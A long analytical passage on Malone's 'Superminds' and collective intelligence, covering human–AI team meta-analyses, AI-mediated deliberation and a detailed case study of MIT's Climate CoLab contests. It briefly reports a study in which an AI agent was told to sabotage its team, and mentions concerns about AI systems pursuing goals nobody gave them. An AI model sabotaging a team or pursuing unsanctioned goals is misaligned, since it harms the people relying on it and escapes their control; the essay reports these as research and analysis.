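Perhaps people could learn when to trust an AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the 2024 data and tentatively finds better results in experiments that told participants how their decisions had turned out. When the AI explained its advice, people and AI together did better than either alone if participants got this feedback, and worse if they didn't. Explanations seem to be of little use to people who never learn whether the advice was good.

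These experiments are also a poor match for what Malone recommends. He wants to replace "humans in the loop" with "computers in the group", but over 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis kept a human in the loop, with a person making the final decision after receiving the program's advice. Only three experiments assigned fixed parts of the job to the person and the machine, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, which supports Malone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this an exploratory association, however, and want controlled experiments. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for that analysis, and the three researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

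Larger teams have similar trouble. For *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) ran 1,482 sessions in which simulated people and AI agents worked on data-analysis problems. Adding collaborators could lower a team's performance when nothing coordinated them. A shared memory and a rule requiring a designated member to approve certain actions improved results, most clearly in teams of three. Because the people were simulated, this is evidence more about coordination than about human beings.

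In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams made up entirely of AI agents performed 6.3 to 41.1 per cent worse than their best member on machine-learning benchmarks, even when the agents knew which member was the expert. An agent told to sabotage the team did little damage, apparently because no single member, expert or saboteur, had much influence. Anyone designing a global mind would face this trade-off, since limiting each member's influence to guard against a bad actor can also stop the group from following the one member who is right.

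This counts against the idea that a planet gets smarter just because more people and machines join the network. It doesn't refute Malone, who has always said that results depend on how people and computers are connected.

### Agreement as evidence of wisdom

AI might also help people work out what they want. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tried this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Participants in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafted a statement meant to win the support of the whole group. The participants criticised the draft and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those written by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

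Reaching agreement doesn't necessarily mean the groups were also wiser. Every trade in the advertising market is also an agreement between two willing parties, but it is a bad one because the person it harms took no part. A group that deliberates can just as easily agree on something that harms people who weren't invited.

The best argument for treating agreement as a sign of truth is a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But a mediator who redrafts a statement until everybody likes it makes their final judgements depend on one another and on the mediator. And if each person starts with less than an even chance of being right, say because they all read the same false story, the majority is even more likely to be wrong than any one of them. The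 theorem also assumes that there is a right answer. That is plausible for the effects of a policy, but philosophers dispute whether it is true of the values behind one.

Agreement still has value. People who have to live under a decision have some claim to shape it, and a divided group may be unable to act at all. But agreement would be better evidence of wisdom if everyone affected had taken part and still endorsed the decision years later, once they knew its results.

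### Who supplies the general intelligence?

In Malone's 2018 account, humans supply general intelligence, and machines supply information, computing power and other specialised abilities, according to MIT News's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article on the book. Malone told Baskin, for *In 'Superminds,' an argument for calm about robots, artificial intelligence, and jobs* (2018), that human-level AI was probably many decades away.

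That division of labour is out of date. A single model can now converse, write software and do mathematics, switching between them without retraining. By 2024 Malone was describing ChatGPT as able to "conduct intelligent conversations about an amazing range of topics". In the 2026 analysis of generative AI, the AI alone significantly outperformed people alone on decision tasks, and the two were closer on creative ones. Malone's book allowed for this change. In a passage that Kirkus Reviews quotes, he writes that people provide "whatever skills and general intelligence the machines don't yet have", but machines have gained these abilities sooner than he expected.

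Malone's framework can still hold after this change, because a supermind doesn't need its human members to be the versatile ones. In 2019 he also named interpersonal and physical skills as human strengths, and his example of a plumber working around awkward pipes in an old building has held up better. He also considered a future in which machines could do everything better and more cheaply. He said people would still want human company, just as they would rather watch people play football than machines. That may well be true, but enjoying people's company doesn't show that they would add to the group's intelligence.

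By 2024 Malone gave people a different job, as managers of computers. However much computers can do, he said, we will probably still want humans to set the goals and judge the results by human values. He had told Guszcza and Schwartz that computers can be managers too, as when traffic lights direct drivers, or when the protein-folding game Foldit scores the shapes that players propose. These examples are reassuring because people decided what the traffic lights and the scores were for.

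It is unclear how well people can do this job when the machine understands the situation better than they do. People need to know what a result is before they can judge it by their values, and in the hotel-review experiment they couldn't tell when to believe the program. But the meta-analyses don't measure the value of a human veto. Each experiment scored performance on measures the researchers had chosen, such as accuracy, so a person who refused to pursue a harmful goal would have lowered the score. Vaccaro and colleagues say that comparing the human-AI combination with people alone makes sense where an AI's behaviour doesn't match human values. Keeping a person in charge may justify some loss of accuracy, provided that person can recognise a harmful goal.

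The dangers Malone named in 2024 were fake news, addictive feeds and killer robots, and he called himself optimistic about the long term. All three are harms from the ways people use computers. Malone did not mention systems that pursue goals nobody gave them, which is part of what worries Schneider about AI services that combine beyond anyone's control. If that happened, we could no longer assume that "people will set the goals".

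### Mulgan, Weyl and Wright

Geoff Mulgan, who then ran the British innovation foundation Nesta, was more worried than Malone even before chatbots. In Nesta's *Collective intelligence as humanity's biggest challenge*, which introduced his book *Big Mind* (2017), he wrote that the great risk was that collective intelligence "won't keep up with artificial intelligence", and that people might end up with brilliant machines but inept systems for making the most important decisions. He attributed this partly to funding. Competitive fields such as defence, finance and marketing pay for most of the tools for large-scale intelligence, so engineers have become good at spotting small differences but much worse at building understanding. Health, the environment and community life, where the gains to society could be larger, have had little influence on the technology.

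Mulgan also argues that a more networked world needs money, common standards and dedicated institutions to become more intelligent, and won't get there by organising itself. In many fields, he says, nobody sees this as their job. The experiments on teams support his point about coordination. He offers little evidence for his claim about investment beyond a complaint by Facebook's former head of data that the best minds of his generation were working on getting people to click ads, though the claim does fit the advertising example. Malone's definition already makes the planet a supermind, while Mulgan says we are a long way short of a global collective intelligence that could solve global problems.

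Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks religions, corporations, markets and democracies are already the superintelligences people fear or hope for. The abstract of his 2025 Berkman Klein Center talk, *How to be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For*, proposes that people, their environment and their machines together become "a collectively self-aware global superintelligence". He would use economic theory to translate between social and technical design, so that engineers could build an idea like community into algorithms and reformers could borrow from neural networks when designing institutions.

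Self-awareness would help with part of the problem. If somebody had measured how much the extra hours of scrolling harmed users, legislators would have known what to tax. But a platform could be self-aware in the way Malone says Apple is, tracking the harm it does as carefully as its profits, and still keep doing that harm. Weyl's proposal needs some way for the people harmed to change what happens.

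Robert Wright comes closest to describing a wiser global mind. According to Anil Ananthaswamy's review in Undark, Wright argues in *The God Test* that people must overcome tribalism and nationalism through "cognitive empathy", or understanding other people's points of view. He recommends mindfulness meditation for seeing the world more objectively, and he thinks AI could help. He asked Google's Gemini about the biases that hinder cognitive empathy, and wrote that it seemed to take readily to the role of "wise elder".

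Ananthaswamy finds a "curious dissonance" in this, because Wright fears what incautious use of AI will do and then turns to the same models for help, though he allows that Wright may be on to something. One conversation with a chatbot is weak evidence that it makes people wiser. Cognitive empathy can also serve any goal. An advertiser who understands how a lonely teenager sees the world can use that understanding to comfort the teenager or to keep them scrolling. Wright hopes the market will produce AI companions that strengthen their users' independence of mind. It might, if users pay for them and can tell which ones work. If advertisers pay, the companies that make the companions will be under the same pressure as those that run the feeds.

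### How readers took the book's speculation

Kirkus praised *Superminds* as "rich in speculation" about how collective thinking might solve big problems. The endorsements on the centre's page are warmer. Vernor Vinge, the novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, wrote that Malone was laying the foundation for a new discipline, "the systems engineering of superminds". On the British publisher's page, the writer Martin Ford looks forward to a "composite super-intelligence" of human communities and AI. Both are excited about what superminds could do. The investor Esther Dyson comes closer to the question of wisdom. She hopes that by imagining such systems in advance we can nudge them "in a positive direction", but she doesn't specify that direction.

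Cocking was more critical. He found plenty in the book on why superminds could be a good thing but few cases where they had changed much, and he said the part on solving the world's problems left him with the question more than a road map. He also asked whether the wisdom of crowds had produced Brexit and Donald Trump's election, and suggested that if so, they showed the limits of deciding by a bare majority. Many people who voted for Brexit or Trump would call those decisions wise.

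## Climate change as the test case

Malone and his colleagues spent more than a decade trying to build a supermind to address climate change. In *The Climate Collaboratorium*, Klein, Malone and colleagues (2006) argued that climate change calls for collective decisions on a global scale because it affects everyone and everyone's actions affect it. Their proposal became Climate CoLab, which the MIT centre launched in 2009 and ran until 2022.

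Malone argues for using a crowd because climate change calls for many kinds of expertise. Scientists broadly agree that something needs to be done, he told MIT Sloan (2017), but working out what to do takes engineering, the economics of technological change, the politics of regulation and the psychology of behaviour. No ministry, firm or university department has all of that expertise. Malone also thinks the usual discussions leave out many clever people. He told Sustainable Brands that without something like the CoLab they have "relatively few ways to be involved".

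In PBS's *How Millions of People Can Help Solve Climate Change*, Malone and two colleagues cited the game Foldit as a precedent. In ten days, its players helped to model a protein from an HIV-like virus, a problem that had stumped scientists for 15 years. Climate plans are harder to check than a protein's shape, and unlike the protein model, they leave some people worse off. Introne, Laubacher and colleagues acknowledged much of this in *The Climate CoLab* (2011), calling climate change a "super-wicked" problem, partly because people disagree about what the problem is and partly because no central authority can carry out a solution. A crowd may well supply missing expertise, but it has no obvious way to provide that authority.

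### Models, debates and votes

Before the system existed, Malone and Klein (2007) described it in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence to Address Global Climate Change* as "a kind of Wikipedia for controversial topics", combined with a simulation game and an electronic democracy. Salon's *How the Internet will stop climate change* (2007) quoted the description with some amusement. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *A New Way to Collaborate*, 220 engineering students in Naples took part in an early trial of the debating part, spending three weeks mapping the arguments about biofuels in Italy. The researchers found the map "remarkably comprehensive". They also estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of active users would have to work as moderators.

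The public site opened in November 2009 with three main parts:

- **Simulation.** A user entered emissions cuts for each region of the world. A fast climate model, C-LEARN, projected the carbon in the atmosphere, the temperature and the sea level, and eleven further models estimated economic costs and effects on things like water and health.
- **Debate.** Users labelled each contribution as a question, a position, an argument for or against, or a comment. Authors could link their plans to positions, so a plan that endorsed halving emissions by 2050 had to enter cuts of about that size.
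- **Voting.** Members voted for one position on each question and for their favourite plan.

The first contest exposed a weakness in the software, which calculated the results of emissions cuts without checking whether they were feasible. When the contest ended in December 2009, the site had 162 registered users, 58 of whom had voted, choosing from 20 plans. The winning plan cut emissions by 99 per cent in every region by 2050. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Malone explained that people liked the plan's low carbon concentration, but that every expert the team asked thought such rapid cuts impossible without a global catastrophe.

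Fifty-eight voters can't tell us much about crowds in general, but the organisers changed the rules straight away. In 2010 expert judges picked four feasible finalists from 29 plans before the public voted, and the winner got 174 of 403 votes. Malone said this used the experts' knowledge of what is feasible and the crowd's knowledge of what the public wants. It is doubtful that this crowd knew what the public wants, since the voters were whoever came to the site. Introne and colleagues report that traffic jumped on 23 November, while voting was open, when one of the winning authors posted about the contest on a popular social media site.

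Experts did even more in later contests. Judges chose semi-finalists and suggested improvements, the authors revised their proposals, and the judges then chose finalists. Members voted for a Popular Choice winner, while the judges made their own awards. Climate CoLab's *Contests and Workspaces* lists the usual criteria as novelty, feasibility, impact and presentation. Volunteers called Impact Assessment Fellows helped authors estimate how their proposals would affect emissions. The judges and advisers came from organizations such as NASA, the World Bank and Stanford. They included George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, and Mary Robinson and Gro Harlem Brundtland, former leaders of Ireland and Norway.

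### Contest webs

The early contests asked people to solve the whole problem at once. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence to Address Climate Change* (Laubacher, 2013) explained the plan to divide the problem by what would be done, where, and by whom. Members would answer the smaller questions, then combine the answers.

In *Putting the Pieces Back Together Again*, Malone, Nickerson and colleagues (2017) call the result a contest web and compare it to the car industry, where one company's seats and another's tyres end up in a third company's car. In 2015 the site ran 15 basic contests on topics such as buildings and transport, six regional contests and one global contest. A regional plan could use any of the basic proposals, and a global plan had to include one plan for each of the six regions. The parts had to be compatible, so a plan could not assume a global carbon tax in one place and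 rule it out in another. They also had to meet the goal together, so parts that achieved a combined cut of 10 per cent were not enough if the goal was 40 per cent.

The judges of the global contest chose "Solar Dollars", a digital currency that would reward emissions cuts around the world. Its European part proposed using Greece as a test laboratory for renewable energy and included a proposal to finance solar projects by selling "green bonds" to the public online.

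Authors could reuse anyone's proposal without permission, and a points system paid the people whose work they used. The judges gave the first-placed global plan 6,000 of the 10,000 points available. Its authors kept 5 per cent, and the rest went to the regional plans in proportion to each region's projected emissions in 2050. Each regional team kept 10 per cent of its share and the basic proposals it had used divided the remainder equally. Suppose a region accounts for 20 per cent of projected emissions and its plan uses six basic proposals:

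| Recipient | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Global team | 5% of 6,000 | 300 |
| Regional plan, in total | 20% of the remaining 5,700 | 1,140 |
| Regional team | 10% of 1,140 | 114 |
| Each basic proposal | One-sixth of the remaining 1,026 | 171 |

This gives people a reason to write basic proposals that many regional teams will want. But a proposal that would cut the region's emissions by a third earns the same 171 points as one that would cut them by a hundredth. Malone and colleagues chose equal shares because they expected regional authors to game the system if asked to rate how important each part was. Equal shares can be gamed too, since a regional team that includes one of its own basic proposals collects 285 points instead of 114.

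The team tested whether people would reuse each other's work and found that they did. Integrated plans drew on other proposals 348 times, and in 72 per cent of those cases the work came from a team with no members in common. Of the 191 proposals that appeared in any larger plan, 40 per cent appeared in more than one. The statistical test is weak, because a single case of reuse would refute its null hypothesis that every proposal is used exactly once. The rules also encouraged reuse, because a global team that wanted to avoid it would have had to write six new regional plans.

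It is less clear whether combining proposals produced better ones. On a scale of 1 to 4, judges gave the integrated finalists an average of 2.6 for feasibility and 2.7 for impact, while the basic finalists averaged 3.0 on both. Neither difference is statistically significant, but with only eight integrated finalists, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Malone and colleagues warn that comparing the two kinds of proposal is like comparing a car with its battery.

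The supply chain also lacks a customer who can use what it produces. Malone and colleagues treat the judges as the buyers at the end of it, but the judges could only award points and prizes. Sponsored contests came closer to having a customer. The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's *Climate CoLab* page lists the World Bank, Nike and several state and city governments among the organisations that ran contests on problems they were working on themselves.

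### Who took part, and whose ideas won

Registered membership rose from 1,537 at the start of 2011 to more than 4,000 by February 2013, more than 33,000 by November 2014 and 78,390 by July 2017. *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles* (Duhaime, Bond and colleagues, 2019) gives the last figure and reports that only 1,284 of those members, or 1.6 per cent, had helped to write a proposal, which was the main work. Others had commented or voted.

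Malone's argument depends on outsiders having good ideas, and a 2015 study by Erik Duhaime, Gary Olson and Malone supports this. According to the MIT centre's page, the ideas judged most promising were 3 to 5 per cent more likely to come from people with less climate experience who had not attended graduate school. Fewer women than men submitted ideas, but those who did were 5 per cent more likely to have them judged promising. Duhaime and colleagues later described the study more cautiously, writing that ideas were "just as likely" to come from these groups as from others. The cautious version is enough for Malone's argument, provided the judges could recognise a good idea. It doesn't show that outsiders in general are as good as experts, since an outsider who writes a full climate proposal is unusual. The membership was also not a cross-section of the public, since 55 per cent had attended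 graduate school in a survey with 2,607 responses.

The recruitment study tested a way to reach people further away. An MIT team had won a 2009 contest to find ten weather balloons across the United States by paying the people who found balloons, the people who recruited the finders, and the people who recruited those recruiters. Climate CoLab adopted the scheme in 2014. If Bob sent the link to Carol, Carol sent it to Dave, and Dave won the $10,000 Grand Prize, then Carol got $1,000, Bob got $500, and so on up the chain.

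More than 36,000 people clicked on a link and 351 joined. Of these recruits, 57 (16 per cent) wrote proposals and 16 (4.6 per cent) became finalists, compared with 1.6 per cent and about 0.3 per cent of other members. Most of the gap in finalists reflects the recruits' greater willingness to write a proposal. Among people who wrote one, 28 per cent of the recruits and 19 per cent of the others became finalists, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.074). The researchers were especially interested in people recruited by someone who was not yet a member, because they came from more distant networks. Five of these people wrote proposals, of whom three became finalists and one won the Grand Prize in 2014. Duhaime and colleagues more or less concede that five people are too few to support a theory.

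### What became of the winners

Winners of the 2010 and 2011 contests presented their plans to United Nations officials and US Congress staff. The other recorded results are mostly products and plans. A University of Calgary team won with HEAT, a web service that uses aerial infrared photographs to show people how much heat their homes waste compared with their neighbours'. The 2015 Grand Prize went to SunSaluter, a solar panel that uses the weight of dripping water to turn with the sun and also filters the water for drinking. The 2016 Grand Prize went to the company Climate Smart for a tool that maps carbon emissions for cities and businesses. A woman who described herself as a "biocentric stay-at-home mom" joined forces with people who had submitted rival proposals. Their global plan eventually had more than 25 authors, many of whom were trying to raise money for it.

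A prize for a working device doesn't show that the platform produced the device or spread its use. The MIT centre's figure of more than 150 "promising solutions" counts the proposals that judges and members selected for awards. To judge the project by its effects, someone would have to follow the winners for several years, compare them with similar finalists who lost, and measure how many proposals people carried out and how much carbon they saved.

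Cocking made a similar complaint in his review of *Superminds* for Irish Tech News. He thought the project potentially good but "in too early and embryonic a stage", with more about how it might help than about where it had helped. The site had been running for more than eight years when the book came out, so its youth does little to explain the shortage of results.

Climate CoLab closed to new work four years later. In August 2022, MIT Sloan's *MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's Climate CoLab spins out* (2022) announced that the project, which had 120,000 members and had run 111 contests, was moving to InnoCentive, the contest community that Malone uses in his first chapter to show that rivals can form a supermind. InnoCentive had more than 500,000 members. Its owner, Wazoku, renamed it Wazoku Crowd that autumn and invited the CoLab's members to join. The old site is now a read-only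 archive, and Climate CoLab's *Migration to Wazoku Crowd and read-only mode* directs future activity to Wazoku's site. The MIT centre presented the move as a way to reach more people.

### Are ideas what is missing?

Andrew Leonard raised the main objection in Salon before the site existed. He wrote that changing the world means "capturing, and wielding, political power", and that clever software for arguing online won't remove that need. Economists would describe the difficulty as free riding, since a country pays the full cost of cutting its own emissions but the benefit goes to everyone.

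Suppose there are ten identical countries. Each can cut its emissions at a cost of $6 billion, and each cut prevents $20 billion of damage, spread evenly, so that every country gains $2 billion. One country's net gain, in billions of dollars, depends on what the others do:

| | The other nine cut | The other nine don't |
|---|---|---|
| It cuts | 20 − 6 = 14 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| It doesn't cut | 18 | 0 |

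The country is $4 billion better off not cutting emissions, whatever the others do. All ten countries reason this way and gain nothing, although each would have gained $14 billion if all had cut. Every country in this example already has the information it needs and a good plan. Even if a contest produced an idea that halved the cost to $3 billion, each country would still lose $1 billion by acting alone.

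Some ideas would make a difference, however. If an invention brought the cost below $2 billion, each country would cut emissions for its own sake. An invention with a local benefit could have the same effect without lowering the cost. SunSaluter, for example, provides clean water to the people who own the panel, and nobody abroad can free-ride on it. If cutting emissions also brought a country $5 billion worth of clean water or healthier air, the country would gain $7 billion for the $6 billion it spent, even if no other country did anything. So the objection is too strong if it means that ideas don't matter, but it does show that the most important ones would make cutting emissions worthwhile for each country on its own.

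A second reply, based on Malone's theory, is that markets, governments and communities are superminds too, so changing their incentives is part of the job. He said in 2014 that many of the key problems were about "how to change human systems" as well as about physics and technology. The CoLab accordingly included political, economic and cultural actions in its classification, and it ran contests on carbon pricing in several years. One winning proposal in 2014 was a US carbon tax, with the revenue used to help poor households, lower corporate taxes and reduce the deficit. In Malone's terms, one supermind, the government, would change prices in another, the market, with voters' consent.

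A national tax of this kind makes firms and households take account of the damage they do, but the government still has to be willing to impose it, and in the example each government does better by leaving the cuts to others. Solar Dollars has the same problem indirectly, because the currency can reward a cut only if someone will exchange goods or money for it, and every country would prefer that others do so.

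Another winning entry addressed this directly by proposing a way for individual countries to charge emission levies on shipping to and from their ports without breaking international law, driving ships to other ports or waiting for a global agreement. In the ten-country example, a levy that cost an outsider $5 billion would reduce its gain from staying out to $13 billion, less than the $14 billion it would get by joining. This idea about incentives came out of an open contest, which counts in Malone's favour. But the levy works only once enough governments charge it, and calling those governments superminds doesn't give any of them a reason to charge it first.

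Climate CoLab's original design aimed at collective decisions, but the project became narrower. *Composite Consensus-Building Process* (2022), in a survey of discussion platforms, says its purpose was "to propose diverse solutions, not to build consensus". Even consensus would not have been enough in the example of the ten governments, because all ten could agree that everyone should cut emissions and each would still gain by breaking its word.
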